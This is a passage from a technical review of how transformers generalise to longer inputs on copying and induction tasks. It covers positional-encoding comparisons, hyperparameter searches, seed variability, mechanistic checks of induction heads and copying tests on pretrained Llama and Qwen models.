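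Models trained on real copying tasks need far less than this. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, no training string contained more than 50 of the 150 symbols, yet the models with APE correctly copied 98.6% of strings of 101 to 150 symbols. A network that uses a general test of whether two tokens are the same learns one rule for all symbols. The unique-copy program has a separate entry for each of 22,500 pairs, so it cannot express this simpler solution. A theory that accounted for the simplicity of a shared rule might give a threshold low enough to use in experiments.

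## Hyperparameter searches and the ranking of positional encodings (2024–2025)

The theory predicts that learned APE generalises on unique copy and that NoPE does not. Testing this takes more than one model of each kind, because a transformer also needs settings unrelated to position, such as the number of layers and heads, the width, the learning rate and the rate of dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training). Accuracy on the training lengths is little help in choosing these settings, because Huang and colleagues found in preliminary runs that different architectures could all reach 100% on those lengths and still differ on longer strings.

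Models trained with identical settings can score alike on a standard test set and still differ widely on longer inputs. *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models* (2018) compares 50 copies of one encoder-decoder network with attention, which differed only in their random seed. All 50 scored above 99% on the standard test set, with a standard deviation well below 0.1. On a set of longer inputs, the standard deviation was 20.63 percentage points, and the standard test scores could not have shown which copies would do well. The copies that did well on longer inputs tended to do badly on inputs with repeats (the correlation was −0.71).

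A comparison of two encodings at a single setting may therefore favour one because the setting suits it better. A hyperparameter search reduces this risk by training each encoding in many configurations and comparing the best ones.

### Choosing among 54 configurations

For their eight algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues tried 1, 2 or 4 layers, 1, 2 or 4 heads, a width of 16, 64 or 256, and a learning rate of 0.001 or 0.0001. That makes 54 configurations for each task and encoding. Dropout stayed at zero. They then chose and scored a model as follows:

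1. Train every configuration on strings of up to 50 symbols and discard those that do not reach 100% accuracy at these lengths.
2. Of the rest, keep the configuration with the highest accuracy on lengths 51 to 100.
3. If several tie, keep the simplest, which means the fewest layers, then the fewest heads, then the smallest width.
4. Retrain the winner with several random seeds, and average the accuracy on lengths 101 to 150 over five runs that reach 100% on the training lengths.

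Each run lasted at most 30,000 steps, with 64 new strings per step, and ended early if the model reached 100% accuracy on a test set of training-length strings. If no configuration reached 100%, as with addition, Huang and colleagues switched to a network with 12 layers, 12 heads and a width of 768, and trained it for up to 60,000 steps. They averaged the results of all runs of this larger network because many stalled at about 99%.

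For unique copy with APE, the search selected a network with two layers, one head per layer and a width of 64. Those are the fewest layers and heads that can implement the induction circuit, which needs one head in each of two layers. With NoPE, the search selected the largest network in the grid, with four layers, four heads and a width of 256. Ties go to the simplest network, so no smaller network that mastered the training lengths can have matched the selected one on lengths 51 to 100.

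### Copying every symbol, every second symbol or every third

APE could win this search simply because the grid was too small for NoPE. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on three versions of unique copy (t-1, t-2 and t-3), with far more configurations for NoPE.

In the t-c task, the model copies every c-th symbol and takes its labels from c positions back, so t-1 is ordinary unique copy. Extra `#` markers after SOS make this pattern work at both ends of the string. A t-2 sequence can look like this:

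`SOS # a c b d SEP a b EOS`

The first `a` has the label SOS, so the model can start copying with the same learned match between SEP and SOS as in ordinary copying. The first `b` has the label `a`, so `b` follows `a` in the output. SEP has the label `b`, so the lookup after `b` lands on SEP, and the model stops. Without the `#`, every label would shift by one symbol and the copy would start in the wrong place.

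For APE, Huang and colleagues fixed the architecture at two layers and one head, which they knew to be enough, and searched over three widths (64, 256 and 512), the same two learning rates, and dropout of 0 or 0.1, for a total of 12 configurations. For NoPE, they combined these options with 2, 3, 4 or 5 layers and 1, 2 or 4 heads, for a total of 144. They again chose the configuration that did best on the length bin just above the training lengths and retrained it with five seeds. This time, a run counted as successful if its accuracy on the training lengths was above 0.99. The test sets also differed, with 5,000 strings in each. They repeated the procedure with training strings of up to 128 symbols.

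With the shorter training strings, APE scored at least 0.977 on lengths 101 to 150, while NoPE scored at most 0.044. The table shows average exact-match accuracy after training on strings of up to 128 symbols, with lengths 129 to 256 as the selection bin. Every average on the training lengths was at least 0.997.

| Task | APE, 129–256 | APE, 257–384 | NoPE, 129–256 | NoPE, 257–384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
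| t-1 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.602 | 0.000 |
| t-2 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.241 | 0.000 |
| t-3 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.058 | 0.000 |

After training on strings of up to 50 symbols, NoPE's accuracy on t-1 fell from 0.770 in the middle bin (51 to 100) to 0.044 in the top bin (101 to 150). A model that copies 77% of strings in the middle bin gets about 99.7% of its tokens right. At that per-token accuracy it would copy about 65% of the strings in the top bin, so its per-token error rate must rise with string length.

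Results on the t-2 and t-3 tasks confirm that output length is not the main difficulty. NoPE does much worse on t-3 than on t-1, even though a t-3 string of 149 tokens has only 49 symbols to copy and so leaves fewer chances for a mistake. This is probably because the model must single out the token three places back, which is harder without positional encodings than finding the one just before. Longer training strings did not help.

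### What the larger search establishes

NoPE had 12 times as many configurations as APE. If the encoding made no difference and every configuration were equally promising, the best of all 156 would be a NoPE model with probability 144/156, or about 92%. The uneven search favoured NoPE, but NoPE still lost all six comparisons. Poor tuning is no longer a plausible explanation for a gap this wide, at least within the ranges that Huang and colleagues tried.

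All six winning NoPE models were at the edge of those ranges, with five layers, the deepest option, and the higher of the two learning rates. Deeper networks or higher learning rates might have done better. A search that finds no good configuration does not prove that none exists. The claim that NoPE must fail at some length rests instead on the proof that no C-RASP program without positional relations solves the task, and that proof concerns all lengths, not 150 or 384 in particular.

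Huang and colleagues fixed two layers and one head because they already knew a solution of that size. Their second comparison therefore does not establish how well APE copies in a network much larger than the task requires, as language models normally are. Dropout also mattered, as 11 of the 12 winners, including all six with APE, used a dropout of 0.1, an option missing from the original grid of 54.

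### Weak points of the protocol

The experimenters choose which network to keep by its scores on strings of 51 to 100 symbols, which are longer than any it trained on. Only the bin from 101 to 150 plays no part in this choice. The protocol therefore measures how well an architecture can generalise when someone tunes it using scores on longer examples. A developer who has only short examples could not run the same search, and might end up with a configuration that does much worse.

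Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, follow a stricter rule for choosing which version of a trained network to score. They score the weights after the last of 40,000 training steps and, as a check, the weights with the lowest loss on training-length inputs. Neither choice uses accuracy on longer inputs.

Dropping failed runs is easier to defend, because the criterion depends only on results at the training lengths and the theory assumes a model that fits its training data perfectly. But an average over five successful runs doesn't show how many runs were needed to get them or how much their results varied. An average of 0.044 could come from five runs near 4%, or from one run at 22% and four at zero.

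Retraining the winning configuration with new seeds strengthens the protocol. In a search over many configurations, one can come first because its run started from favourable random weights, and retraining removes this luck from the reported score. It does not recover a better configuration that lost because its own run was unlucky. This may have lowered NoPE's score, since its accuracy in the middle bin was far from perfect.

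The comparison covers only learned APE and NoPE, so it does not show where RoPE, ALiBi, T5's relative bias or sinusoidal encoding would rank. The scores also do not reflect a practical drawback of learned APE. Experimenters must set a maximum input length before training and give the model a vector for every position.

### Why the 2023 ranking came out differently

In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues had ranked NoPE first. The two studies differ in nearly everything that could affect the order.

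| | 2023 ranking | 2024 copying comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute encoding | sinusoidal | learned, with random offsets |
| Tasks | ten, combined into a mean rank | three versions of unique copy |
| Longest test strings | twice the training length | three times the training length |
| Layers | 12 | 2 for APE, 2 to 5 for NoPE |
| Learning rates tried | 0.00001 to 0.00005 | 0.0001 and 0.001 |
| Choice of settings | one setting for all encodings | best score on the next length bin |
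| Training data | fixed set of 100,000 examples, 15% of it for validation | new strings at every step |

The most important difference is in the first row. The APE that lost in 2023 was sinusoidal, whereas the one that won in 2024 used learned vectors with random offsets. These offsets solve the problem that led Kazemnejad and colleagues to leave out learned vectors. Huang and colleagues overlook this difference when they cite the 2023 study as evidence that NoPE and APE may be hard for other general-purpose encodings to beat. The 2023 ranking supports this for NoPE but not for APE, because the sinusoidal encoding did poorly.

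The choice of tasks explains much of the remaining difference in rankings. A mean rank over ten tasks favours an encoding that does reasonably well on all of them. Sorting, one of the ten, needs no positional information, so NoPE is at no disadvantage there. Copying does need it, but the 2023 tests stopped at twice the training length, before the lengths at which NoPE collapses on the t-1 task.

Model size and learning rate could also have affected the rankings. The two-layer APE model with a width of 64 has roughly 130,000 weights, about 800 times fewer than the 107 million of the 2023 models. NoPE did best at the greatest depth available in the 2024 search, so the 12 layers of the 2023 models may have suited it. The learning rates in the two studies do not overlap, and Kazemnejad and colleagues tried only a few within a narrow range. A fair test would run every encoding through the same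 wide search on the same tasks.

The two results are compatible, because NoPE can be a good default for a mixture of tasks at up to twice the training length and still fail at copying beyond that length. However, the broader 2023 conclusion that explicit positional encodings are unnecessary for length generalisation does not hold for copying.

### Better extrapolation, weaker induction

*How Do Position Encodings Affect Length Generalization?* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2025) ranked the encodings in yet another order. It studied in-context function learning, in which the model receives example pairs of an input x and its output y, then predicts y for a new x. In the linear regression task, x consists of 20 numbers and y is a weighted sum of them. The weights are new in every sequence, so the model has to infer them from the examples. Length here means the number of examples.

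Lin and colleagues first trained a GPT-2 model with learned APE on up to 40 examples, and it failed on longer sequences. The vectors for the later positions had received no training, so this failure is consistent with the success of APE in copying. They then compared NoPE, ALiBi, FIRE and Dynamic YaRN in a model with 16 layers and 25 million weights. FIRE uses a small network to turn the distance between two tokens into a number, which it adds to their attention score. Dynamic YaRN adjusts the rotation angles of RoPE when the input is longer than in training.

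On linear regression, the NoPE model's errors began to rise at about twice the training length, while the models with positional encodings continued to extrapolate. The best encoding extended the usable length to more than eight times the training length. ALiBi and FIRE were the most stable across the harder tasks, although FIRE lost accuracy on long inputs in one of them. Dynamic YaRN did not generalise well beyond linear regression. The encodings performed similarly on two easy tasks, and on parity all of them did little better than guessing.

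Lin and colleagues then tested whether the models still behaved as if they had induction heads. They repeated a block of 50 examples four times and asked for the output of an x that had already appeared. An induction-like model should attend to the y that followed this x earlier. The NoPE model did this, but the pattern was much less clear with the other encodings.

In a second test, the researchers gave the model the same example repeatedly. A model that looks up earlier examples should be right from the second copy onwards. Repetition caused no errors with NoPE or Dynamic YaRN, but ALiBi's errors accumulated with distance, and FIRE also made wrong predictions within the model's maximum length. Lin and colleagues conclude that positional encodings improve extrapolation but weaken induction ability.

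The evidence for this trade-off is only suggestive. Dynamic YaRN passes one test but does not clearly pass the other. The first test relies on attention weights, which show which tokens a head attends to but not whether the model uses the information from them. Each score in the main comparison is an average over 1,280 test sequences, which reduces noise from the test data but not from the training run.

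The induction task also favours NoPE because the order of the examples does not matter, so the model only has to associate each y with its own x. Copying depends on the order of every symbol, so a NoPE model that does well on induction with repeated examples may still be unable to copy long strings.

The deepest NoPE models performed best in the copying search, but when Lin and colleagues compared models of 12, 25 and 84 million weights on linear regression, NoPE got worse as the model grew.

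### How much depends on the random seed

A ranking of positional encodings is reliable only to the extent that it separates the effect of the encoding from that of the random seed. The seed determines the initial weights and often the order of the training data, and either can change what a model does on longer inputs.

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports ten runs of an addition model with FIRE. Accuracy on 100-digit sums could be nearly perfect, but it varied widely between seeds. To find the source of this variation, the paper tests 15 more models, which combine three sets of initial weights with five orders of the training data. Accuracy on longer sums again varied considerably. The variation also appeared with other positional encodings, so the paper attributes it to the initial weights and the data order.

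Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained transformers with six layers, six heads and RoPE. A model trained only to copy strings of up to 16 characters failed on longer ones. The team then trained copying together with an induction-style retrieval task on strings of up to 32 characters, in which the model had to return the character that followed each occurrence of a query. Across five runs that used the same data and differed only in their initial weights, copying worked well beyond 16 characters in some runs but not all.

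Copying did not improve when Cai and colleagues replaced retrieval with string reversal, which also used longer inputs, so longer strings alone do not explain the gain. A poor score for RoPE on copying may therefore reflect the training tasks as much as the encoding. A ranking based on models trained only on copying would not show this.

Length generalisation also depends on when training stops. In experiments on addition, Cai and colleagues saw accuracy on longer inputs rise and fall repeatedly during training. Stopping at 100% accuracy on the training lengths, as in the 54-configuration search, may therefore end training when accuracy on longer strings is either high or low.

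Goo and colleagues recently estimated the size of these effects, though on a different task and with a network that combines recurrence with attention. The network reads random digits from 0 to 4 and keeps a running total modulo 5. Seven baseline runs, trained on sequences of up to 40 digits, gave the right total at length 80 in 69.21% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 22.42 points. Adding attention over the network's own memory updates in the top layer gave almost the same average, 70.81%, but cut the standard deviation to 8.26 points.

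If scores vary between runs as much as the baseline's, the average of seven runs has a standard error of about 8.5 points. Each result in the 2023 ranking averages three runs, which raises the standard error to about 13 points. Detecting a true difference of ten points between two models 80% of the time would then take roughly 80 runs of each. Copying scores may vary less than this, but a small difference between encodings is weak evidence unless the spread has been measured. The gap between APE and NoPE on unique copy, 94 points in the top bin after training on up to 50 symbols, is too large for even this much noise to explain.

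## Checking whether a model learned a mechanism or memorised positions (2023–2026)

Even the wide gap between APE and NoPE on unique copy shows little about how the successful models copy. Researchers have to examine the attention weights, position vectors and weight matrices to find out whether these models run the induction circuit, whether their rule works the same way at every position, and how close it is to breaking.

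### A network that is right up to half its context

Huang and colleagues constructed a network by hand to show that perfect accuracy on shorter inputs does not settle which algorithm a model runs. It performs the induction-head task correctly on every sequence of up to half its context length, wherever the sequence starts, and makes mistakes on longer ones. The ordinary circuit has one previous-token head, but this network has two, and each is reliable in only part of the context. For a context of 400 tokens, they label each position as follows:

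| Position | Label from head A | Label from head B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | token one place back | token two places back |
| 101–300 | token one place back | token one place back |
| 301–400 | token two places back | token one place back |

If the current token is at position 300 or earlier, the second layer looks it up among head A's labels. After position 300, it uses head B's labels. (The published proof states this switch the wrong way round, but its closing example uses the version given here.)

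The network relies on head A up to position 300, where all of head A's labels are correct. Past position 300 it relies on head B, whose labels are correct after position 100. A 200-token sequence that runs past position 300 must start after position 100, so training on 200-token sequences never exposes a wrong label, even with random offsets. But if a sequence fills all 400 positions and the query at position 400 first occurred at position 40, the network skips a token and returns the wrong one, because head B has put the matching label at position 42 instead of 41.

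A unique-copy test would not expose the fault even at full length. Copying looks back at most about half the sequence, so from positions beyond 300 it only retrieves tokens from positions beyond 100. The model fails only when it retrieves over a longer distance, which is a good reason to test both copying and retrieval.

The faulty network's complexity stays bounded as the context grows, and its first-layer heads attend at most two positions back. The theory excludes it only by requiring that position vectors affect the computation through distance alone. Huang and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training favours solutions that meet this requirement when the training examples appear at random offsets, partly because these solutions tend to be simpler. The faulty network, for example, needs two heads per layer when one would be enough.

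### Offset variance

Huang and colleagues could measure whether trained models meet this requirement. In a model with learned APE, each pair of positions contributes a fixed amount to a head's attention score, regardless of which tokens are there. If the head treats all positions alike, this amount is the same for positions 7 and 8 as for positions 207 and 208. Offset variance is the average squared difference between each pair's contribution and the mean for all pairs at the same distance. A head that depends only on distance has an offset variance of zero.

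They computed the variance for every head in five small models that generalised well, one each for binary majority, interleaved majority, majority, sort and unique copy. Most heads had very low values. One head in the interleaved-majority model had a variance of only 0.098 even though it relied heavily on position, adding about 2 to the score at even distances and subtracting about 1.5 at odd ones.

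The exception was the first-layer head of the unique-copy model, which should supply the previous token and had a variance of 8.39. Its raw scores were high at short distances, low at intermediate ones and high again at very long ones, and they drifted along the context. Huang and colleagues then applied the softmax within windows of 50 positions, starting at five different places. In every window the head put about 0.8 of its attention on the preceding position and less than 0.2 on any other, so it was a previous-token head despite the variation in its raw scores.

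Offset variance can overstate a problem because softmax depends only on the differences between scores within a row. Adding 3 to every score for one query position raises the variance but leaves the attention weights unchanged. The follow-up check uses a window of 50 positions, which leaves out the long distances at which the raw scores rise again, and copying a 150-symbol string takes 302 positions. All five models succeeded, so the measurement does not show that high offset variance predicts failure.

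Huang and colleagues made the same check on GPT-2 Small, a pretrained language model with 144 heads. Some of its heads had far higher offset variances, up to 142.1. The head with the highest variance still attended mainly to nearby positions, except near the start of the context.

Another experiment tested position vectors without any language task. They trained 200 vectors, together with a query and a key matrix, to reproduce a chosen relation between positions within windows of 50, then measured the error in windows of 100 and 150. The relation "exactly c places back" carried over well with 256-dimensional vectors, as did periodic relations with 32-dimensional ones. Relations that were neither local nor periodic, such as "the distance is a prime number", carried over poorly at both sizes. Unique copy needs the "exactly c places back" relation, so learned vectors can extend that step beyond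 the training distances if they have enough dimensions.

### Finding the previous token at new positions

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a head attends to the wrong position or attends too weakly to the right one. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, distinguished these two failures on a very small task, in which a single attention head receives a random sequence drawn from 20 symbols and must return the symbol a fixed number of places before the last one. They trained the head on lengths 8 to 16, tested it on lengths up to 48, and recorded where its attention peaked.

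With RoPE, the peak was at the correct distance for every seed and every length. RoPE scores depend on position only through distance, so the distance that wins at length 16 also wins at length 48 unless some newly available distance scores higher. Accuracy still fell from 1.00 to 0.83 when the target was the symbol one place back, because the softmax spread attention over more positions. Singh and colleagues fitted a formula for the weight on the target, and for this case it gives

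weight = 1 / (0.82 + 0.022 (L − 1)),

where L is the sequence length. The weight is about 0.87 at length 16 and 0.54 at length 48. The head has the right rule and gradually loses its grip on it, as the earlier calculation of softmax margins suggests.

With learned APE, accuracy outside the training lengths was about 0.07, compared with 0.05 for guessing, and attention stayed fixed on positions inside the training range. Interpolating or rescaling the trained position vectors did not help. But these models were trained without random offsets, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that randomising positions in training removes this failure, so their title is too strong a claim about learned APE.

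Their guarantee for RoPE also applies only to the score in one head. A model with several layers can combine heads into a rule that depends on length. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) describes a RoPE copying model whose attention pattern helps it find its place at training lengths but breaks up at longer ones.

Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, found a subtler failure in two-layer models with absolute positional encodings. They trained the models on random text in which certain trigger tokens are always followed by the same partner within a sequence, so an induction head can learn the partner from the trigger's first occurrence and predict it at later ones. They then inspected the first layer's key matrix and counted how often a position's strongest match was the one just before it. After training on 256-token sequences,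 the model with absolute encodings lacked most of these associations after position 128, while the model with relative encodings had stored over 90% of those it needed.

Here the late positions did occur in training, but the failure probably happened because they rarely mattered. Wang and Sato cite an earlier theorem by Bietti and others, which shows that, for a single step of gradient descent, the learned link between positions t − 1 and t shrinks in proportion to 1/t and also depends on the probability that the trigger first appears at position t − 1. A trigger has usually appeared well before position 200, so the model gains little from a good label there. Random offsets should reduce this bias, since they let a sequence start anywhere in the context.

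Wang and Sato also trained both versions on 128 tokens and tested them on 256:

| Encoding | Accuracy, to 128 | Accuracy, to 256 | Attention score, to 128 | Attention score, to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.828 | 0.793 | 0.546 | 0.198 |
| Relative | 0.873 | 0.897 | 0.951 | 0.934 |

The absolute model's attention score fell by almost two thirds, but its accuracy fell by only 3.5 points. Most triggers have probably occurred early in the sequence, where the labels still work, so the model seldom uses the broken part of its mechanism. A test set in which every trigger first appears after position 128 would be much harder for it.

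The relative model has a different weakness. It learns the link between "one place back" and each token separately, so Wang and Sato expect its induction mechanism to fail on tokens that never occurred in training. An absolute previous-token head matches positions to positions, regardless of the token. This matters for unique copy, where longer strings need larger alphabets and experimenters must make sure training covers every symbol.

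### Similar loss, different algorithms

Trained models can diverge much as the hand-built network does. In an informal experiment, one researcher trained small attention-only transformers on 24-letter strings, each a random six-letter block repeated four times. One model had two layers. The other had one layer with "smeared keys", which mix information about the previous token into each key and so let a single layer form an induction head. The two-layer model had a test loss of 1.40, and the one-layer model 1.24. Even a perfect model would have a test loss of about 0.7 to 0.8, because the first block is unpredictable.

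The researcher then gave both models two different blocks in a row, such as `XYZRSTABCDEF`, and measured the loss on two possible continuations. A lower loss means the model assigns that continuation a higher probability.

| Continuation | One layer, smeared keys | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| First block again (`XYZRST`...) | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Second block again (`ABCDEF`...) | 0.73 | 6.42 |

The two-layer model strongly predicted the first block, while the one-layer model weakly predicted the second. Judging by the weights, this is probably because two of the one-layer model's heads copy the letter five places back, which is always correct when blocks have six letters. At `F`, for example, the letter five places back is `A`. The model memorised this distance, and the training data could not reveal that because every block had the same length.

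The weights also made it possible to predict a failure that did not show up in the average loss. Both models had learned to suppress the current letter when predicting the next one, since random strings seldom repeat a letter immediately. The loss of both rose to 2.31 on strings with doubled letters, such as `AABBCC`, which were valid but rare training examples.

The variety of the training strings can determine which kind of solution a model finds. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained models on 64-token sequences over a vocabulary of 64 symbols. Every sequence contained a segment of 10 to 19 tokens that occurred twice, with random tokens around it. The out-of-distribution test used 25-token segments and drew all symbols with equal probability, whereas some symbols were much more common in training. The main model had two attention layers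 with one head each and used RoPE.

At first the model learned only which symbols were common, and its predictions ignored the repeated segment. At around step 2,000, the error fell abruptly on both the ordinary and the out-of-distribution test. At the same time, the weights of the two heads became aligned, so that the label the first head wrote for a token matched the query the second head formed from that same token. A one-layer model did not get past the first stage in 20,000 steps.

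Song and colleagues then tested each head separately. On uniformly random tokens, where token frequencies give no help, the first head still attended to the previous token. For the second head, they removed positional information and checked whether each token matched itself most strongly. Previous-token attention and self-matching both rose along with out-of-distribution accuracy. This is much better evidence for the induction circuit than the accuracy curve alone.

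This is only a mild test of length, because the sequences still have 64 tokens. The two copies of a 25-token segment start 25 to 38 places apart, compared with 10 to 53 in training, so the second head never has to look back further than before. The change in symbol frequencies is the harder part of the test.

In a variant, Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool instead of generating new ones. With 1,000 segments the model learned to copy, and with 750 it learned more slowly. Below 740 it did not learn the rule within 20,000 steps, though with small pools it could still memorise the segments and score well on the training distribution. With a pool of 100, both heads attended along fixed diagonals unrelated to where the repeat was in a new sequence.

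### Extracting the program

Attention patterns give clues about a model's algorithm, but the experimenter still has to guess what it is. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract the algorithm from the weights as a program. They first rewrite the whole transformer in a language called D-RASP, whose variables hold tokens and positions instead of uninterpretable activations. This translation preserves the model's behaviour if its normalisation layers are close to linear. They then remove every part whose removal hardly changes the output, and replace the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "key equals query" where they can. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent letter in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

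An extraction counts as successful if the program gives the same answers as the model, at every scored token, on at least 90% of inputs. For unique copy, the extracted program is the induction circuit, with one attention step for the labels and one for the lookup. A constant bias towards EOS ends the copy when the lookup returns nothing else. Nobody supplied the circuit in advance, so this is the most direct evidence that a model trained on unique copy learns it.

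The method also shows that models trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. When strings could repeat single symbols but not pairs of adjacent symbols, it recovered two programs from trained models. One gathers statistics on runs of three tokens in a feed-forward layer, and the other uses only attention.

Models generalised to longer strings on eight of the algorithmic tasks but not on the other three. Extraction succeeded for all eight and for none of the three. On a separate set of formal languages, it succeeded for 9 of the 14 on which models generalised and for none of the other three. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues take this as evidence that generalising models often run short programs, while the others rely on more complicated computations.

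The contrast comes partly from the test. The models trained on strings of up to 50 symbols, but a program has to match its model on strings of up to 150. A model that breaks down beyond its training lengths may give erratic answers there that a short program can hardly reproduce, even though the model might still follow a simple rule below length 50. A 90% match also allows exceptions, and the method so far works only on models with learned APE.

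### Does an induction score measure copying?

Most studies of larger models use a check that needs less compute, the induction score, also called Olsson and colleagues' prefix-matching score. It measures attention, so it can miss copying that happens elsewhere in the network. For example, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) adds a separate copying component to the end of an otherwise ordinary language model. The component compares the model's final vector at the current position with those at earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights, and gives each token the total weight of the positions where it occurs. A learned gate mixes this prediction with the ordinary one.

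Godey and Artzi tested 1.7-billion-weight models on a block of random tokens repeated once, and counted every head that scored above 0.3 as an induction head. On sequences of 128 tokens, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads and the models with the copying component had 4. The copying models with full attention, or a mixture of full and short-range attention, still predicted the second block almost perfectly at every length tested, while the ordinary models got worse as the blocks grew. At 2,048 tokens, well within the training context, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8, worse than the 10.8 it would get by guessing uniformly.

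The number of induction heads is therefore a poor guide to how well a model copies. The added component does the same job as these heads but is not included in the count, so the comparison does not show that good copying needs few of them. The score may still be informative among models of the same design. Disabling the heads and measuring the loss of accuracy, as researchers do with pretrained models, is a better test of whether a model depends on them.

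A model with high induction scores can also predict the wrong token, because its output layer must still turn the retrieved information into a prediction. Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million weights on sequences that repeat a single random symbol throughout. Every earlier position holds the right answer, so attention has almost nothing to find. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, the ordinary model reached only 34% accuracy, while the copy-paste model solved the task at every vocabulary size. They attribute the failure to the output layer, which compresses the training signal from half a million symbols into a vector of 576 numbers. Small copying experiments seldom use more than a few hundred symbols, so this problem is probably minor there, but a copying failure in a large language model may come from the output layer rather than the induction heads.

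## The same tasks on pretrained models (2025–2026)

Most of the models discussed so far were small and trained from scratch on the task itself. Large language models have many more layers and are pretrained on billions of tokens of varied text. Either difference could let them copy in ways that small models do not learn. Veitsman and colleagues tested this on a family of ten tasks. They found that pretraining strengthens some abilities far more than others, but that the limits known from small models remain.

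### Ten tasks and what the theory predicts

Six of the tasks test induction-style retrieval, and four test copying, forwards or backwards, with or without repeats. The retrieval examples in the table all use the string `a c d b c e`. The last column shows whether the task has a program in C-RASP, the counting language from the theory of Huang and colleagues. The theory predicts length generalisation for tasks that have one.

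| Task | Input | Correct output | C-RASP program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of a unique query | query `d` | `b` | yes |
| Left of a unique query | query `d` | `c` | yes |
| Right of the first occurrence | query `c` | `d` | yes |
| Left of the first occurrence | query `c` | `a` | yes |
| Right of the last occurrence | query `c` | `e` | no |
| Left of the last occurrence | query `c` | `b` | no |
| Unique copy, forwards | `a c b` | `a c b` | yes |
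| Unique copy, backwards | `a c b` | `b c a` | yes |
| Repeated copy, forwards | `a b a a` | `a b a a` | no |
| Repeated copy, backwards | `a b a a` | `a a b a` | no |

First and last occurrences differ because of the causal mask. Each position can attend to all earlier tokens, so a model can check whether each symbol has occurred before, mark the first occurrences while reading the string, and run the induction circuit on those alone. It cannot mark last occurrences in the same way, because later tokens are masked. Only the query position, at the end, can attend to the whole string, and from there the model would have to pick the nearest of several equally good matches at an unlimited distance. Veitsman and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can do this by reducing the task to one that Huang and colleagues had already ruled out, identifying the last symbol before a run of filler.

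Finding the token to the left of a query is in theory as hard as finding the token to its right, because both lookups use the previous-token head's labels, which mark each token with the one before it. In `a c d b c e`, the `d` has the label `c` and the `b` has the label `d`. Given the query `d`, an induction head finds the position labelled `d` and returns its token, `b`. An anti-induction head finds the position that holds the token `d` and returns its label, `c`. Repeating the anti-induction lookup copies a string backwards.

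### Prompting Llama and Qwen

Veitsman and colleagues first tested what pretrained models can do without further training. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models from 2024: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion. A prompt usually contained five solved examples, then a test string of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 letters and digits, separated by spaces so that each character became its own token. They used 1,500 test strings for each length.

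In every matched pair of tasks, the rightward or forward version scored higher, whatever the model, prompt or length. The gap was smaller in larger and instruction-tuned models but never disappeared. It also appeared when the prompt contained only examples, so misunderstanding the words "left" and "right" cannot be the cause.

The other results fit the theory less well. Models often failed to retrieve the neighbour of a repeated query, even for the first occurrence, which should be learnable at any length according to the theory. Forward copying of strings with repeats was nearly perfect, although the theory predicts that it does not generalise to all lengths.

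Neither result contradicts the theory, which concerns lengths beyond those in training. Strings of 50 characters are surely well within the lengths seen in pretraining, and they are easy to copy by matching several tokens at once. If the characters are drawn at random from the 62 letters and digits, a 50-character string contains about 20 pairs of equal characters, but only about one string in 200 repeats a three-character run.

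The low retrieval scores also depended strongly on the prompt. Veitsman and colleagues tried 20 templates, and the one with bare examples scored worst on most retrieval tasks. The best one gave a formal mathematical definition and a worked example. Some errors may therefore come from ambiguous prompts, since a few examples can leave it unclear which occurrence to use. For forward copying, five bare examples were enough.

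### Errors in 500-token paragraphs

To test whether repetition makes longer text harder to copy, Veitsman and colleagues asked the same models to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens. They built 1,500 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a mock Latin filler text, so that the models could not use meaning to find their place. The script shuffled the words within sentences and sometimes repeated single words or whole sentences. Repetition left each paragraph with only about 70 distinct tokens.

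They called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it at different places in the paragraph, and unambiguous otherwise. An induction head that matches a single token should make errors only after ambiguous tokens. They then used an alignment algorithm designed for comparing protein sequences to match each output to its source and find every point where an error followed a correct stretch.

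In every model tested, almost all errors began at ambiguous tokens. In one example, the source ended with "tempora magnam" and a full stop, but "magnam" had been followed by "velit" earlier in the paragraph. The model wrote "velit" instead of the full stop, repeated a phrase it had already copied, and stopped only when it reached "tempora magnam" again. This single wrong lookup added 14 extra tokens to the copy.

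Some of this pattern would arise by chance. About 45% of the distinct tokens in a paragraph were ambiguous, and their share of the running text was probably larger, because a token that occurs only once cannot be ambiguous. But if errors had been spread evenly through the text, many would have begun at unambiguous tokens, and hardly any did.

Veitsman and colleagues did not set out to measure exact-match accuracy. They analysed only outputs of roughly the right length, to exclude cases where the model had misunderstood the request, so the experiment shows where errors occur but not how common they are. Texts of 500 tokens are not in themselves too long to copy, since in a control even the smallest models copied 500 paragraphs of similar length from April 2025 research papers without a mistake. But those papers differ from Lorem Ipsum in meaning as well as repetition, so the control does not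 establish that repetition alone causes the errors.

A second practical test compared copying a list in its original order with copying it in reverse. The models received 10 to 25 changes from a software project, newest first, each with a random seven-character code. They had to write out the list either in the same order, which is needed to undo the changes, or in reverse, which is needed to apply them elsewhere. The Llama models were almost perfect in the original order and worse in reverse. The Qwen models scored 10% or less even with five changes, so their results don't show whether direction mattered.

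### Fine-tuning on one task at a time

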